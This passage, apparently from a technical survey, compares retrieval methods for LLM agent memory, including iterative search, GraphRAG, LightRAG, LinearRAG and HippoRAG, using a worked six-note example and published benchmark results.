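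Training the planner raised accuracy on LoCoMo from 68.4% to 77.4%, compared with 73.3% for an untrained planner with 30 billion parameters. On 101 LongMemEval-S questions, the trained planner scored 71.3% and the large untrained one 67.3%. The trained planner found 55.5% of the needed evidence on LoCoMo in its first round and 80.5% after later rounds. At least 92% of the improvement after the first round came by round five. On LoCoMo, however, GPT-4o-mini did better with the full history (71.8%) than with MERA (67.0%).

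### What repetition costs

Repeated searching takes more time and tokens almost entirely because of the model calls between searches. ReFind averaged about 2.5 searches and five model calls per question. On LongMemEval-S it took roughly 41 seconds per question in later runs and 119 in the first timed run. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to the model provider's servers. The one-search version made two calls and took about 15 seconds. MERA made 6.6 calls and took 48 seconds, or 156 with the large planner. It used 15,000 to 17,000 tokens per question, in addition to those used to extract the facts.

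These delays are acceptable for a background task but long for a chat. A builder can limit them by answering simple questions from one search and searching again only when the reader reports that something is missing.

### When repeated search goes wrong

An early mistake can misdirect every later search. Suppose an agent is asked where Tomás's manager works, and it first reads an old note saying that Marta managed him last year. It may then search for Marta's office, find that she works in Porto, and wrongly answer "Porto", even though every note it used was true when written.

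Rules that hide earlier results make such mistakes harder to correct. In ReFind, results that the agent doesn't save disappear after the next search, and later searches exclude their sessions. MERA also excludes evidence that it has already viewed. If its first search returned N4 without N1, the verifier would have no reason to accept a note about Priya. By the time a later search showed that she was the manager, N4 would no longer be available.

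An agent can also stop searching too soon. One LongMemEval question asks on which social media platform the user gained the most followers in the past month. In its first round, MERA found that the user had gained 120 followers on Twitter and that their Facebook count was stable, which looks like enough to answer. Only in the third round did it find the correct answer, TikTok, where the user had gained about 200.

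The trained planner stopped searching before it had found all the marked evidence on 27% of LoCoMo questions, and the small untrained planner did so on 53%. Part of the evidence may still be enough for a correct answer. Deng and colleagues examined 655 wrong answers on LoCoMo and attributed 3.8% to stopping early, 27.2% to failed retrieval and 63.5% to errors the model made after the system had found the evidence. A language model assigned some of these labels, so the shares are approximate.

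Repeating a search is riskiest when the history doesn't contain the answer, because every extra search is another chance to find something that resembles one. An agent asked "What is Priya allergic to?" might find N3, about Tomás and peanuts, then N5, about a lunch with his manager, and answer "peanuts". ReFind's instructions increase this risk by telling the agent to save anything that might be relevant.

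Zhu and Wu let the model cite only entries it has opened and require it to decline to answer if it can't cite support. This prevents invented sources, but an agent could still open N3 and cite it for Priya's allergy. MERA's verifier checks whether each result helps with the question, but MERA was still weakest on LoCoMo questions that had no answer in the history.

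## Building a knowledge graph and summarising it: GraphRAG

The methods so far return individual notes, but the answer to some questions is spread over the whole store. If someone asks an agent "What has this project been about?" after three months of work, a search may return ten notes that happen to contain the word "project". *From Local to Global* (Edge, Trinh et al., 2024) introduced Microsoft's GraphRAG for questions like this. A language model turns the whole store into a knowledge graph in advance. An algorithm then divides the graph into groups of closely linked entities, and the model summarises each group. Many later papers use the name "GraphRAG" for any retrieval method that builds a graph, so Microsoft's system is also called MS-GraphRAG.

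### From text to graph

Edge and colleagues split the text into chunks of 600 tokens, with an overlap of 100. A language model lists the entities in each chunk, with a name, a type (such as person or organization) and a short description for each. It then identifies pairs of clearly related entities, describes each relation and scores its strength. It can also extract claims, or factual statements about an entity, such as dates and events.

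Longer chunks need fewer model calls, but the model overlooks more in them. GPT-4 found almost twice as many entity references with 600-token chunks as with 2,400-token chunks. To recover some of the missed entities, GraphRAG asks the model whether it missed any and requires a yes or no answer. If the answer is yes, it tells the model that "MANY entities were missed in the last extraction" and has it try again.

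Important entities usually turn up in several chunks. GraphRAG merges two entities if their names match exactly, and the model condenses their descriptions into one. A relation that appears several times becomes a single edge whose weight is the number of repetitions.

The six notes could produce this graph:

| Note | Edges |
|---|---|
| N1 | Priya – Tomás (manages); Priya – Lisbon office (joined) |
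| N2 | E-4471 – full disk (caused by) |
| N3 | Tomás – peanuts (allergic to) |
| N4 | Priya – Oslo office (moved to) |
| N5 | Tomás – Satay House (lunch booked) |
| N6 | new release – payment service (reverted after it crashed) |

The graph has ten nodes and seven edges, in three separate pieces. One piece contains Tomás, Priya and everything linked to them. The build failure and the reverted release each form a piece of their own, because N2 and N6 share no entity with any other note.

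Merging helps with Q3 ("Which city does Tomás's manager work in now?"). Priya appears in both N1 and N4, so the model writes one description from the two notes, perhaps "Priya manages Tomás. She joined the Lisbon office in March and moved to Oslo in May." This is enough to answer Q3, but it wouldn't be if the model left out the dates and wrote "Priya has worked in Lisbon and Oslo".

Peanuts and Satay House are both one edge away from Tomás, so a search that returns his neighbours will find the allergy along with the lunch booking.

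### Extraction errors

Exact name matching fails when people write a name in different ways. If N3 had said "Tomas" without the accent, the graph would have a second person with a peanut allergy and no link to Satay House. Edge and colleagues argue that GraphRAG copes with duplicates because they usually end up in the same group and therefore the same summary. That is plausible when the duplicates share neighbours, but "Tomas" would have only one neighbour, peanuts. Exact matching would also merge two colleagues named Priya into one node with both people's offices.

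The unnamed manager in N5 could also become a separate node, "Tomás's manager". It would have no link to Oslo, so a search could reach the right person and still not find where she works.

*LinearRAG* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives examples of relations that change or lose their meaning when a model extracts them as triples. The model can drop the "not" from "Einstein did not win the Nobel Prize for his theory of relativity". "Rachel reluctantly agreed to go running with Phoebe" doesn't fit into one triple without losing the reluctance. Because the model reads one chunk at a time, it can also describe related things inconsistently across chunks, and nothing reconciles the descriptions afterwards.

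Extraction also leaves things out. In *RAG vs. GraphRAG*, Han, Shomer and colleagues (2025) built graphs with GPT-4o-mini and checked whether they contained the entities that answered the test questions. The graphs contained only about 66% of these entities for both HotpotQA (multi-hop questions about Wikipedia) and Natural Questions (mostly simple questions from web searches). Linking each node and edge to its source text avoids some of this loss.

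### Communities and summaries

GraphRAG calls its groups communities. A common way to judge a division into communities is modularity, which compares the number of edges inside each community with the number that chance would produce:

modularity = sum over communities of ( e / m − (d / 2m)² )

Here m is the number of edges in the whole graph, e is the number inside the community, and d is the sum of the edge counts of the community's nodes. The squared term is the share of edges expected to fall inside the community if the edges were rearranged at random and each node kept its number of edges.

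Treating each of the three pieces of the six-note graph as a community gives a modularity of 0.45. Dividing the largest piece in two raises it to 0.56, the highest possible value for this graph. This split puts Priya in a community with the Lisbon and Oslo offices and Tomás in another with peanuts and Satay House. The edge recording that Priya manages Tomás runs between the two communities, so it may be missing from both summaries unless one of the descriptions mentions it.

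GraphRAG finds communities with the Leiden algorithm. It then looks for smaller communities inside each one and repeats this until it can't divide them further. In an 8,564-node graph of podcast transcripts, Edge and colleagues found 34 communities at the top level and 1,310 at the lowest.

The model then writes a report on each community, starting at the lowest level. The program fills the prompt with descriptions of the community's nodes and edges, beginning with edges between the best-connected nodes, until it reaches a token limit. In a large community around Tomás, an allergy he mentioned once would be among the last of his edges added. At higher levels, if the descriptions don't all fit, the program replaces some of them with the shorter reports from the level below.

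Edge and colleagues wrote the default report prompt for analysts who study organizations, and it asks about legal compliance and reputation. Someone building an agent's memory should rewrite it to ask for things like decisions, open tasks and dates.

### Global and local search

For a question about the whole collection, GraphRAG uses a map-reduce procedure called global search. The program shuffles all the reports at one level and divides them into batches. In the map step, the model writes a partial answer from each batch and scores its helpfulness from 0 to 100. The program drops answers that score 0 and sorts the rest from highest to lowest. In the reduce step, the model writes a final answer from as many of these partial answers as fit in its context window.

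For "What has been going on with Tomás's team?", the reports on Tomás and Priya would contribute the lunch, the allergy and the office moves. The report on the reverted release might get a score of 0, because N6 contains no names. If Tomás's team made that release, the answer would leave out what was probably the most important event of June.

Local search suits questions about particular people or things. The program matches the question to entities in the graph and gives the reader the neighbourhoods of those entities, along with reports on lower-level communities. For Q3, it would start at Tomás, reach Priya next to him and, if her description is good, find that she moved to Oslo.

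### The 2024 evaluation

Edge and colleagues tested global search on about 1 million tokens of podcast transcripts and 1.7 million tokens of news articles. For each collection, a language model generated five types of user, five tasks for each user and five questions for each task, giving 125 questions per collection. A typical question was "How do guests perceive the impact of privacy laws on technology development?" There were no reference answers, so a language model compared pairs of answers and picked the better one.

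GraphRAG's answers were judged more comprehensive than those from ordinary embedding search in 72% to 83% of comparisons, and were judged to offer a more diverse range of perspectives in 62% to 82%. Embedding search gave more direct answers, and results were mixed on which method better helped a reader make a judgment.

However, most of the gain seems to come from reading the whole collection, and that doesn't require a graph. Edge and colleagues also ran the map-reduce procedure on the raw text. GraphRAG's best levels beat this version on comprehensiveness in only 57% of comparisons on the podcasts and 64% on the news. They found no significant difference between the two methods in the number of separate factual claims per answer. Both averaged between 31 and 34, while embedding search averaged about 26.

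The top-level podcast reports were 2.6% as long as the transcripts, and answers based on them were only slightly worse than answers based on lower-level reports. The saved tokens matter if people ask many broad questions about the same text. Edge and colleagues did not measure how often the answers contained false statements.

### LightRAG

*LightRAG* (Guo, Xia and colleagues, 2024) keeps the extracted graph but drops the communities. Each entity and relation has one or more searchable keys and a paragraph that summarizes the source text about it. An entity's key is its name. A relation can have several keys, including broader themes, so the edge between Priya and the Oslo office could have "relocation" as a key.

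LightRAG uses a model to extract two kinds of keywords from each question. It searches entities with specific keywords, such as "Tomás", and relations with broad ones, such as "place of work". It then adds the neighbours of everything it found and gives the reader the combined paragraphs and source excerpts. For Q3, the broad search could find the move to Oslo directly, while the specific search finds Tomás and Priya, who is linked to him in the graph.

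Guo and colleagues compared LightRAG with other methods on collections of textbooks, using a question generator and judge like those in GraphRAG's evaluation. LightRAG won 60% to 85% of comparisons with ordinary embedding search and 50% to 55% of those with GraphRAG.

Zeng, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *How Significant Are the Real Performance Gains?*, found serious problems with this kind of evaluation. When they compared two sets of LightRAG answers to the same questions, the judge preferred whichever came first, and win rates could differ by more than 30 points. It also preferred longer answers, and its verdicts changed from one run to the next. Some of the generated questions had little to do with the text, such as one for a Harry Potter novel that asked for quantitative methods to predict box office success.

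Zeng and colleagues then showed the judge each pair in both orders, made the answers similar in length, allowed ties and repeated the test several times. With these changes, LightRAG's 72% to 28% win over ordinary RAG became a slight loss. Zeng and colleagues say the original evaluation always put LightRAG's answer first, but Guo and colleagues say they alternated the order. Whoever is right, the original result is still in doubt, because the judge's preference for long answers doesn't depend on the order. Han and colleagues also found that a judge's choice between two summaries can depend heavily on which comes first.

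### LinearRAG: a graph without a language model

Zhuang and colleagues' LinearRAG does not extract relations, because the original text already states them and the reader can interpret them there. It splits each passage into sentences, finds the names in them with a small entity-recognition program, and links each entity to the sentences and passages that mention it. "Priya" therefore links N1 to N4, although the graph does not record that she manages anyone. Adding a new note requires processing only that note.

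The search starts from the entities in the question and spreads to others through sentences that resemble the question. In each round, an entity's new score is the larger of its old score and this sum:

sum over the sentences that mention it of (similarity of the sentence to the question × total score of the entities in the sentence)

For Q3, Tomás starts with a score of 1. If N1 has a similarity of 0.6 to the question, Priya gets 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 in the first round. LinearRAG drops entities whose scores fall below a threshold, then ranks the passages with Personalized PageRank, starting from the remaining entities and the passages' own similarity to the question. N4 should rise in the ranking because it mentions Priya.

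Entity recognizers mainly detect people, places and organizations. They may find nothing in N2 or N6 and may ignore "peanuts", so LinearRAG would have to retrieve those notes by their similarity to the question. Different spellings of the same name also remain a problem.

Zhuang and colleagues tested LinearRAG and its competitors with the same embedding model, and each system passed five results to GPT-4o-mini. The table shows the percentage of answers that a language model judged correct. MuSiQue and 2WikiMultiHopQA contain multi-hop questions, and the medical set comes from treatment guidelines.

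| Method | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA | MuSiQue | Medical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding search | 58.6 | 43.0 | 29.6 | 61.7 |
| LightRAG | 59.5 | 39.0 | 28.6 | 54.4 |
| LinearRAG | 66.5 | 63.7 | 37.0 | 63.7 |

LightRAG was worse than embedding search on three of the four sets, despite its large wins in Guo and colleagues' evaluation. LinearRAG led on all four, by 21 points on 2WikiMultiHopQA but only 2 points on the medical set. *GraphContainer* (2026) also found that a graph without extracted relations can work well. Linking each text to its nearest neighbours gave better results than the other two construction methods on both of the paper's datasets.

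### Comparisons with ordinary RAG

Han and colleagues ran GraphRAG and ordinary embedding search on the same questions with the same reader, Llama-3.1-8B. All the questions had reference answers, so they didn't need a judge to decide which of two answers was richer. The table's first two columns give F1 scores, and the others give accuracy on MultiHop-RAG, a set of questions about news articles.

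| Method | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MultiHop-RAG, all | Questions about time | Questions with no answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding search | 64.8 | 60.0 | 67.0 | 30.7 | 96.0 |
| GraphRAG, local search | 63.0 | 61.7 | 69.0 | 50.6 | 80.1 |
| GraphRAG, global search | 54.5 | 45.2 | 64.4 | 53.3 | 19.3 |
| Extracted triples only | 34.3 | 25.0 | 41.2 | 18.7 | 98.7 |

Local search was about as good as embedding search overall and much better on questions about time. Global search lost detail and answered about four out of five unanswerable questions. Triples without their source text were far worse on nearly everything.

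In *When to use Graphs in RAG*, Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested graph methods on old novels and medical guidelines. The table gives accuracy in percent. The ordinary RAG system used a reranker.

| Collection and question type | Ordinary RAG | GraphRAG | LightRAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novels, simple facts | 60.9 | 49.3 | 58.6 |
| Novels, complex reasoning | 42.9 | 50.9 | 49.1 |
| Novels, summaries | 51.3 | 64.4 | 48.9 |
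| Medical, simple facts | 64.7 | 38.6 | 63.3 |
| Medical, complex reasoning | 58.6 | 47.0 | 61.3 |
| Medical, summaries | 65.8 | 41.9 | 63.1 |

Xiang and colleagues conclude that graphs help with complex reasoning and summaries, while ordinary RAG is sufficient for simple facts. In their tests, GraphRAG's results fit this conclusion only on the novels, because on the medical guidelines it did worse than ordinary RAG on every type of question. GraphRAG also needed prompts of tens of thousands of tokens, compared with about 900 for ordinary RAG.

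Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *BM25 Wins at Scale*, used text that looks more like an office assistant's memory. Their collection contains a fictional company's chat threads, tickets, emails and wiki pages, some outdated or misfiled. With 1,144 documents and the same reader for every method, BM25 scored 74.7, embedding search 58.1, LightRAG 48.0, LinearRAG 46.2 and GraphRAG's local search 45.9. LinearRAG had beaten embedding search on all four of its developers' test sets, but scored about 12 points lower than it here. Wang and colleagues did not test global search, so their result is weak evidence about broad questions.

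The results vary partly because systems use graphs differently. *Controlled Evaluation of Graph and Multimodal Augmentation in RAG* (2026) points out that in one system the graph changes which passages are retrieved, while in another it only adds facts to the prompt.

### What suits an agent's memory

GraphRAG suits an agent whose users often ask broad questions about a long history, such as "What has this project been about?" or "What keeps going wrong with our builds?" Merging also reduces repetition. Forty reports of E-4471 become a few edges whose high weights record how often the error occurred, so the reports no longer fill a top-ten list. But the communities are based on links between entities and ignore time, so an account of how the project developed from March to June depends on whether the summaries include dates.

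GraphRAG is a poor choice for Q1 ("What caused E-4471?") and other questions about details. A report on a large community may not mention that the disk was full, while the keyword search finds N2 without any model calls. For occasional broad questions, a builder can run map-reduce on the raw notes. That takes more tokens per question, but there is no graph to maintain.

The graph is harder to maintain for an agent than for a fixed document collection, because every session adds to it. When N4 arrives on 18 May, any report that puts Priya in Lisbon becomes out of date, and so does every higher-level report that draws on it.

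New edges can also change the communities themselves. Suppose that in July the assistant notes that Tomás has moved to the Oslo office and that Priya has recommended Satay House. With these two new edges, modularity is higher when Priya and Tomás are in one community (0.37) than in two (0.34). A new report then has to replace their two old ones, although most of the facts in the old reports are still true.

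Guo and colleagues, who developed the competing system LightRAG, estimated how many tokens GraphRAG would need to update its reports on a collection of legal texts with 1,399 communities. If the collection doubled in size, GraphRAG would have to write about 2,800 reports of 5,000 tokens each, or 14 million tokens. This assumes that it rewrites every existing report. An agent makes much smaller additions, but it makes them daily. LightRAG adds new nodes and edges to the existing graph and has no community reports to rewrite.

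A builder who wants the reports can update them less often. *Graph-Based Personalized Memory for LLM Agents* (Nguyen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes GAM, which keeps new messages in a temporary graph and adds them to the main graph only when an event is complete. Rewriting the reports weekly would also work, provided that each report is dated and the agent searches the raw notes for anything newer.

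Deletion is harder because derived text can keep the deleted information. If Tomás asks the assistant to forget his allergy, deleting N3 does not remove "allergic to peanuts" from his entity's description or from the reports that draw on it. Nguyen and colleagues note that links from summaries back to their sources make such corrections possible but do not guarantee them. They consider it an open question how reliably current systems update everything derived from deleted text.

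## Following links between memories: HippoRAG

HippoRAG uses its graph only to choose which original notes to return, whereas GraphRAG and LightRAG use a model to write new text about the graph and give that text to the reader. Jiménez Gutiérrez, Shu and colleagues (2024) designed it for questions like Q3 ("Which city does Tomás's manager work in now?"), where part of the answer is in a note that shares no words with the question. A repeated search can find such a note in a later round, but HippoRAG tries to find it in one search by following links.

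HippoRAG is named after the hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory. Teyler and Discenna proposed in 1986 that the neocortex stores memories and the hippocampus holds an index of linked pointers to them, so that a partial cue can bring back a complete memory. In HippoRAG, a language model stands in for the neocortex and a knowledge graph for the index. The analogy explains the design but isn't evidence that the method works. In *Equivalence of Personalized PageRank and Successor Representations*, Millidge (2025) showed that HippoRAG's search algorithm is mathematically equivalent to a leading model of how the hippocampus supports navigation, but considers it unclear whether the hippocampus retrieves memories in such a sophisticated way.

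### Building the index

A language model first lists the names in each passage, then writes triples with that list in its prompt. The triples can also contain ordinary concepts, such as "full disk". Every subject and object becomes a node, and the program records how often each node occurs in each passage, so it can go from a node back to the text. The six notes give the same graph as in the previous section, with ten nodes and seven edges.

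HippoRAG then adds edges between similar names. An embedding model encodes every node, and the program links any two whose cosine similarity is above 0.8. "Tomás" and "Tomas" would probably get such an edge, whereas GraphRAG's exact matching would leave them unconnected. On MuSiQue, there were about 192,000 of these edges and about 107,000 extracted triples. Without the edges, recall@5 fell from 89.1% to 85.6% on 2WikiMultiHopQA, where most of the relevant concepts are names.

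Similar names can also refer to different things. "Lisbon office" and "Oslo office" could easily be close enough to get an edge, just as "black tea" and "iced tea" were in the measurements by S and colleagues. The search would then treat the two offices as near-synonyms.

New notes only add nodes and edges, so HippoRAG has no community reports to rewrite when the history grows.

### From the question to the starting nodes

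When a question arrives, a language model extracts the names in it, and the embedding model matches each name to the most similar node. The only name in Q3 is "Tomás".

HippoRAG gives rarer nodes more weight, much as BM25 does with words. It divides each starting node's weight by the number of passages the node came from, a weighting that Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues call node specificity. In the question "Is Satay House safe for Tomás?", Satay House gets three times as much weight as Tomás because it appears in one note and he appears in three. Q3 has only one starting node, so the weighting doesn't affect it.

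### Personalized PageRank

Imagine a walker who starts at Tomás and moves along the graph's edges at random. Before each move, there is a fixed probability that the walker jumps back to the start instead. Personalized PageRank computes the share of time the walker spends at each node in the long run:

score of a node = r × s + (1 − r) × sum over its neighbours of (neighbour's score / neighbour's number of edges)

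Here r is the restart probability, which HippoRAG sets to 0.5, and s is the node's share of the restarts. For Q3, s is 1 for Tomás and 0 for every other node. The program starts from a rough guess and applies the formula repeatedly until the scores stop changing.

The next table gives the result for Q3, assuming that all edges count equally and the walker can use them in both directions.

| Node | Neighbours | Score |
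|---|---|---|
| Tomás | Priya, peanuts, Satay House | 0.625 |
| Priya | Tomás, Lisbon office, Oslo office | 0.125 |
| Peanuts | Tomás | 0.104 |
| Satay House | Tomás | 0.104 |
| Lisbon office | Priya | 0.021 |
| Oslo office | Priya | 0.021 |
| The four nodes from N2 and N6 | each other, in pairs | 0 |

Priya's score, for example, is 0.5 × (0.625 / 3 + 0.021 + 0.021) = 0.125. Tomás has three edges, so he passes a third of his score along each, while each office passes its whole score along its one edge.

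To rank the notes, HippoRAG adds up the scores of the nodes that occur in each one.

| Note | Nodes in it | Score |
|---|---|---|
| N1 (Priya, Lisbon, Tomás's manager) | Tomás, Priya, Lisbon office | 0.771 |
| N3 (Tomás, peanuts) | Tomás, peanuts | 0.729 |
| N5 (lunch, Tomás and his manager) | Tomás, Satay House | 0.729 |
| N4 (Priya, Oslo) | Priya, Oslo office | 0.146 |
| N2 and N6 | none that the walker reaches | 0 |

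The walk finds N4, which BM25 scored zero, but ranks it fourth, behind two notes about Tomás that don't help. Every note that mentions him gets 0.625 for that alone, and notes that don't mention him can't reach that score. This hardly matters when the search returns five of six notes. But if Tomás had thirty edges instead of three, each from a different note, N4's score would fall to 0.015 and thirty notes would rank above it, so a search that returns ten notes would leave it out.

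Lisbon and Oslo also have exactly the same score, so the reader would have to choose between them by the dates of the notes.

### Questions with several starting points

The walk is more useful when a question names several things that share a neighbour. For "Who has worked in both Lisbon and Oslo?", the walker restarts at both offices, and Priya gets the highest score, 0.313. Notes N1 and N4 score 0.677 and 0.615, while N3 and N5 each score only 0.073. Keyword search would find the same two notes in this small store. But if twenty people had joined the Lisbon office and twenty had moved to Oslo, keyword search would match all those notes about equally, while the walk would favor Priya because she gets score from both offices.

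Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues call these path-finding questions. One example is which Stanford professor works on the neuroscience of Alzheimer's, when no single passage mentions both Stanford and Alzheimer's. HippoRAG ranked Thomas Südhof, the right answer, first. A dense retriever and a repeated search returned other professors. Repeated search has trouble here because it would have to check many Stanford professors or many Alzheimer's researchers to find the one who is both. The evidence for this advantage is only a few examples the researchers built by hand.

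### The 2024 experiments

Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues tested HippoRAG on 1,000 questions from each of three multi-hop datasets based on Wikipedia. GPT-3.5 extracted the triples, and ColBERTv2, a multi-vector model that also served as a baseline, produced the embeddings. They also tested IRCoT, in which the model alternates between reasoning and searching for up to four rounds. The table gives recall@5 in percent.

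| Method | MuSiQue | 2WikiMultiHopQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 41.2 | 61.9 | 72.2 |
| ColBERTv2 | 49.2 | 68.2 | 79.3 |
| HippoRAG | 51.9 | 89.1 | 77.7 |
| IRCoT with ColBERTv2 | 53.7 | 74.4 | 82.0 |
| IRCoT with HippoRAG | 57.6 | 93.9 | 83.0 |

HippoRAG beat ColBERTv2 by 21 points on 2WikiMultiHopQA and by less than 3 on MuSiQue, and it was slightly worse on HotpotQA. Part of the gain on 2WikiMultiHopQA comes from that dataset's focus on named entities, which suits HippoRAG. On MuSiQue, HippoRAG returned all the needed passages in its first five results for only 22.4% of questions, compared with 16.1% for ColBERTv2. Replacing ColBERTv2 with HippoRAG raised answer F1 from 43.3 to 59.5 on 2WikiMultiHopQA and from 26.4 to 29.8 on MuSiQue, but lowered it from 57.7 to 55.0 on HotpotQA.

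The walk substantially improves HippoRAG's recall. Ranking passages by the starting nodes alone reduced average recall@5 across the three datasets from 72.9% to 56.2%. Giving the direct neighbours a small score as well raised it to only 59.2%.

Combining HippoRAG with IRCoT's repeated search gave the highest recall on all three sets. Searching with HippoRAG alone cost about $0.10 and took three minutes for a thousand questions, while IRCoT cost $1 to $3 and took 20 to 40 minutes. But HippoRAG also has to extract triples from the passages first, which IRCoT doesn't, and this cost about $15 for 10,000 passages. At those prices, HippoRAG becomes cheaper overall after somewhere between 5,000 and 17,000 questions, more than many agents will ever ask of their history. Model prices have changed since 2024, but both methods use paid model calls, so the comparison is probably still roughly right.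 Users waiting for an answer benefit from HippoRAG's faster search from the first question.

### Where the original fails

The 2024 paper also examines 100 of HippoRAG's errors on MuSiQue. In 48%, the system had extracted too little from the question. From "When was one internet browser's version of Windows 8 made accessible?", it extracted only "Windows 8", so the walk started from nothing related to browsers or release dates. *In-depth Analysis of Graph-based RAG in a Unified Framework* (2025) reports the same kind of failure, in which HippoRAG extracted only one of the two entities a question needed.

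HippoRAG ranks the six notes identically for "What is Tomás allergic to?" and Q3, with N1 first, because Tomás is the only name in either question. Q2 ("Why did we undo the rollout?") contains no names, so the walk may have no starting point.

Missing or incorrect triples caused another 28% of the errors. For example, the model overlooked a song title that the question depended on, and left out the years of a war. Extraction was also worse on longer passages. On a 0-to-100 measure of agreement with hand-written triples, GPT-3.5 scored 71.8 on the ten shortest passages in a small test and 53.9 on the ten longest. In the remaining 24% of errors, the starting nodes and triples were fine, but the walk didn't lead to the right passages.

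### HippoRAG 2

Jiménez Gutiérrez, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *From RAG to Memory*, changed how the search starts and what the graph contains. HippoRAG 2 works as follows:

- **Passages become nodes.** Each passage has an edge to every phrase that the model extracted from it. The program ranks passages by their own PageRank scores instead of adding up the scores of their phrases.
- **The whole question is matched to triples.** The embedding model compares the question with every triple and keeps the five closest, so words like "manager" now count.
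- **A language model filters the triples.** It sees the question and the five triples and keeps only the relevant ones. If none are left, the system returns the results of an ordinary embedding search.
- **The walk starts from phrases and passages.** Up to five phrases from the remaining triples are starting nodes. So is every passage, with a weight of 0.05 times its similarity to the question.

For Q3, the triple (Priya, manages, Tomás) should be among the five closest, and the filter should keep it. The walk can then start from Priya as well as Tomás. If both get equal starting weight, all edges are weighted equally and the passages get no starting weight, N1 scores 0.071, N4 scores 0.043, and N3 and N5 score 0.037 each. This moves N4 from fourth place to second. It would stay in the top two even if Tomás had thirty edges, because each note about him would then get only a small part of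 his score.

The table shows F1 scores on seven question sets, with Llama-3.3-70B as the reader. The embedding search and both versions of HippoRAG used the same encoder, NV-Embed-v2, which has 7 billion parameters.

| Question set | Type | No retrieval | Embedding search | HippoRAG | HippoRAG 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Simple facts | 54.9 | 61.9 | 55.3 | 63.3 |
| PopQA | Simple facts | 32.5 | 55.7 | 55.9 | 56.2 |
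| MuSiQue | Multi-hop | 26.1 | 45.7 | 35.1 | 48.6 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | Multi-hop | 42.8 | 61.5 | 71.8 | 71.0 |
| HotpotQA | Multi-hop | 47.3 | 75.3 | 63.5 | 75.5 |
| LV-Eval | Multi-hop | 6.0 | 9.8 | 8.4 | 12.9 |
| NarrativeQA | Whole novels | 12.9 | 25.7 | 16.3 | 25.9 |

With the better embedding model, the original HippoRAG fell behind plain embedding search on five of the seven sets. HippoRAG 2 fixes this, but its only large gain over embedding search is again on 2WikiMultiHopQA. It leads by about 3 points on MuSiQue and LV-Eval, though LV-Eval has only 124 questions. The two methods are effectively tied on HotpotQA, PopQA and the novels. HippoRAG 2 raised recall@5 by an average of 7 points on the three multi-hop sets with marked evidence.

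Scores without retrieval are high on the Wikipedia-based sets because the reader model had learned many of the answers in training. LV-Eval replaces keywords to prevent this. An agent's history is more like LV-Eval in this respect, since a model's training data doesn't include who manages Tomás.

Comparisons with other graph systems depend heavily on the setup. LightRAG scored 1.6 on MuSiQue in this experiment. *Breaking the Static Graph* (Lau, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used the same reader with a different extraction model and measured 43.0 for LightRAG and 43.2 for HippoRAG 2. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, LightRAG still scored far lower than HippoRAG 2 in that paper, at 49.7 against 68.1.

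### Which changes helped

Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues then changed parts of HippoRAG 2 one at a time. The table gives recall@5, averaged over MuSiQue, 2WikiMultiHopQA and HotpotQA.

| Version | Recall@5 |
|---|---|
| Full HippoRAG 2 | 87.1 |
| No triple filter | 86.4 |
| No passage nodes | 81.0 |
| Names from the question matched to nodes, as in HippoRAG | 74.6 |
| Whole question matched to nodes | 59.6 |

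Matching the question to triples helped most. The filter added less than a point and is the only step in the search that needs a language model, so a builder who wants faster searches could probably leave it out.

The filter also makes mistakes. The researchers looked at 100 questions for which HippoRAG 2 had missed some of the evidence. Before filtering, 7 of them had no matched triple containing a phrase from the needed passages, and after filtering, 26 had none. In one case, all five triples concerned Bernhard Lichtenberg, the priest named in the question, and the filter deleted them all. In half of the 100 cases, the walk missed some of the evidence even though at least half of the starting phrases came from the right passages.

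HippoRAG 2's index is cheaper to build than other graph indexes. Indexing MuSiQue's 11,656 passages took 9.2 million input tokens and 3.0 million output tokens, compared with 115.5 million and 36.1 million for GraphRAG. The HippoRAG 2 index cost less than $2 to build with GPT-4o-mini's discounted batch service.

### The walk ignores what the relations mean

HippoRAG 2 uses the words of a triple to choose where the walk starts, but ignores them after that. Once the walk reaches Priya, it follows her edges to Tomás, Lisbon and Oslo in the same way whether the question is about her manager or her office.

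*SHREK* (Syahfaril, Doan and Joshi, 2026) tested a retriever that keeps the relation on every edge. It starts from the names in the question, explores only the nearby part of the graph and uses the relations to discard unpromising steps. It then joins passages end to end and scores them together with a cross-encoder, instead of running PageRank. This addresses reranking's problem with Q3, because the cross-encoder can process N1 and N4 together.

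SHREK averaged 1.1 points of F1 below HippoRAG 2 on the same seven question sets. It was 9.7 points behind on 2WikiMultiHopQA and 3.5 behind on MuSiQue. It led by 6.6 on PopQA, but the two systems retrieved the needed passages about equally often there, and Syahfaril and colleagues suspect the difference comes from answer length. Joining passages worked for two hops and got worse from three onward. SHREK can return nothing if it finds no starting entity. It also has no triple filter and no embedding search to fall back on, so the comparison doesn't show how much the relations contribute.

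### Heavily linked nodes

A random walk tends to end up at nodes with many edges. When Lau and colleagues measured this on 100 MuSiQue questions, the most heavily linked 1% of nodes received 45.7% of the walk's probability in HippoRAG 2. Such nodes are often generic, like "United States" or "Song", and they draw the walk away from the less connected entity that joins two facts. In their test, HippoRAG 2 found all the needed passages for 30.5% of MuSiQue questions, compared with 21.1% for plain embedding search.

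CatRAG asks a language model to rate the edges around the starting nodes for each question. It removes irrelevant edges and multiplies the weight of the most relevant by up to five. It also adds the names in the question as weak starting nodes and strengthens the edges to passages that support the filtered triples. Together, these changes raised the share of MuSiQue questions with complete evidence from 30.5% to 34.6%, and the share of HoVer claims, which take three or four passages to check, from 34.8% to 42.5%. The most linked 1% of nodes still received 42.5% of the probability, so CatRAG reduces this concentration only slightly. The ratings also add model calls while the user waits.

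Other papers have changed the walk in similar ways. *MemORAI* (2026) weights it by each memory's similarity to the question, so a relevant memory with few edges can still rank high. In *Read the Route* (2026), the reader adjusts the starting points and edge weights over several rounds.

An agent's history is particularly prone to this problem because the same few people appear in almost everything. Paul, Sharma and Sareen (2026), in *GAAMA*, built a graph of triples from the LoCoMo conversations and found that the two speakers had edges to as many as 336 nodes. Starting a walk from a speaker raises nearly every message's score by the same amount, which does little to rank them. Their own system has no nodes for people and instead links memories through topics, none of which had more than 28 edges.

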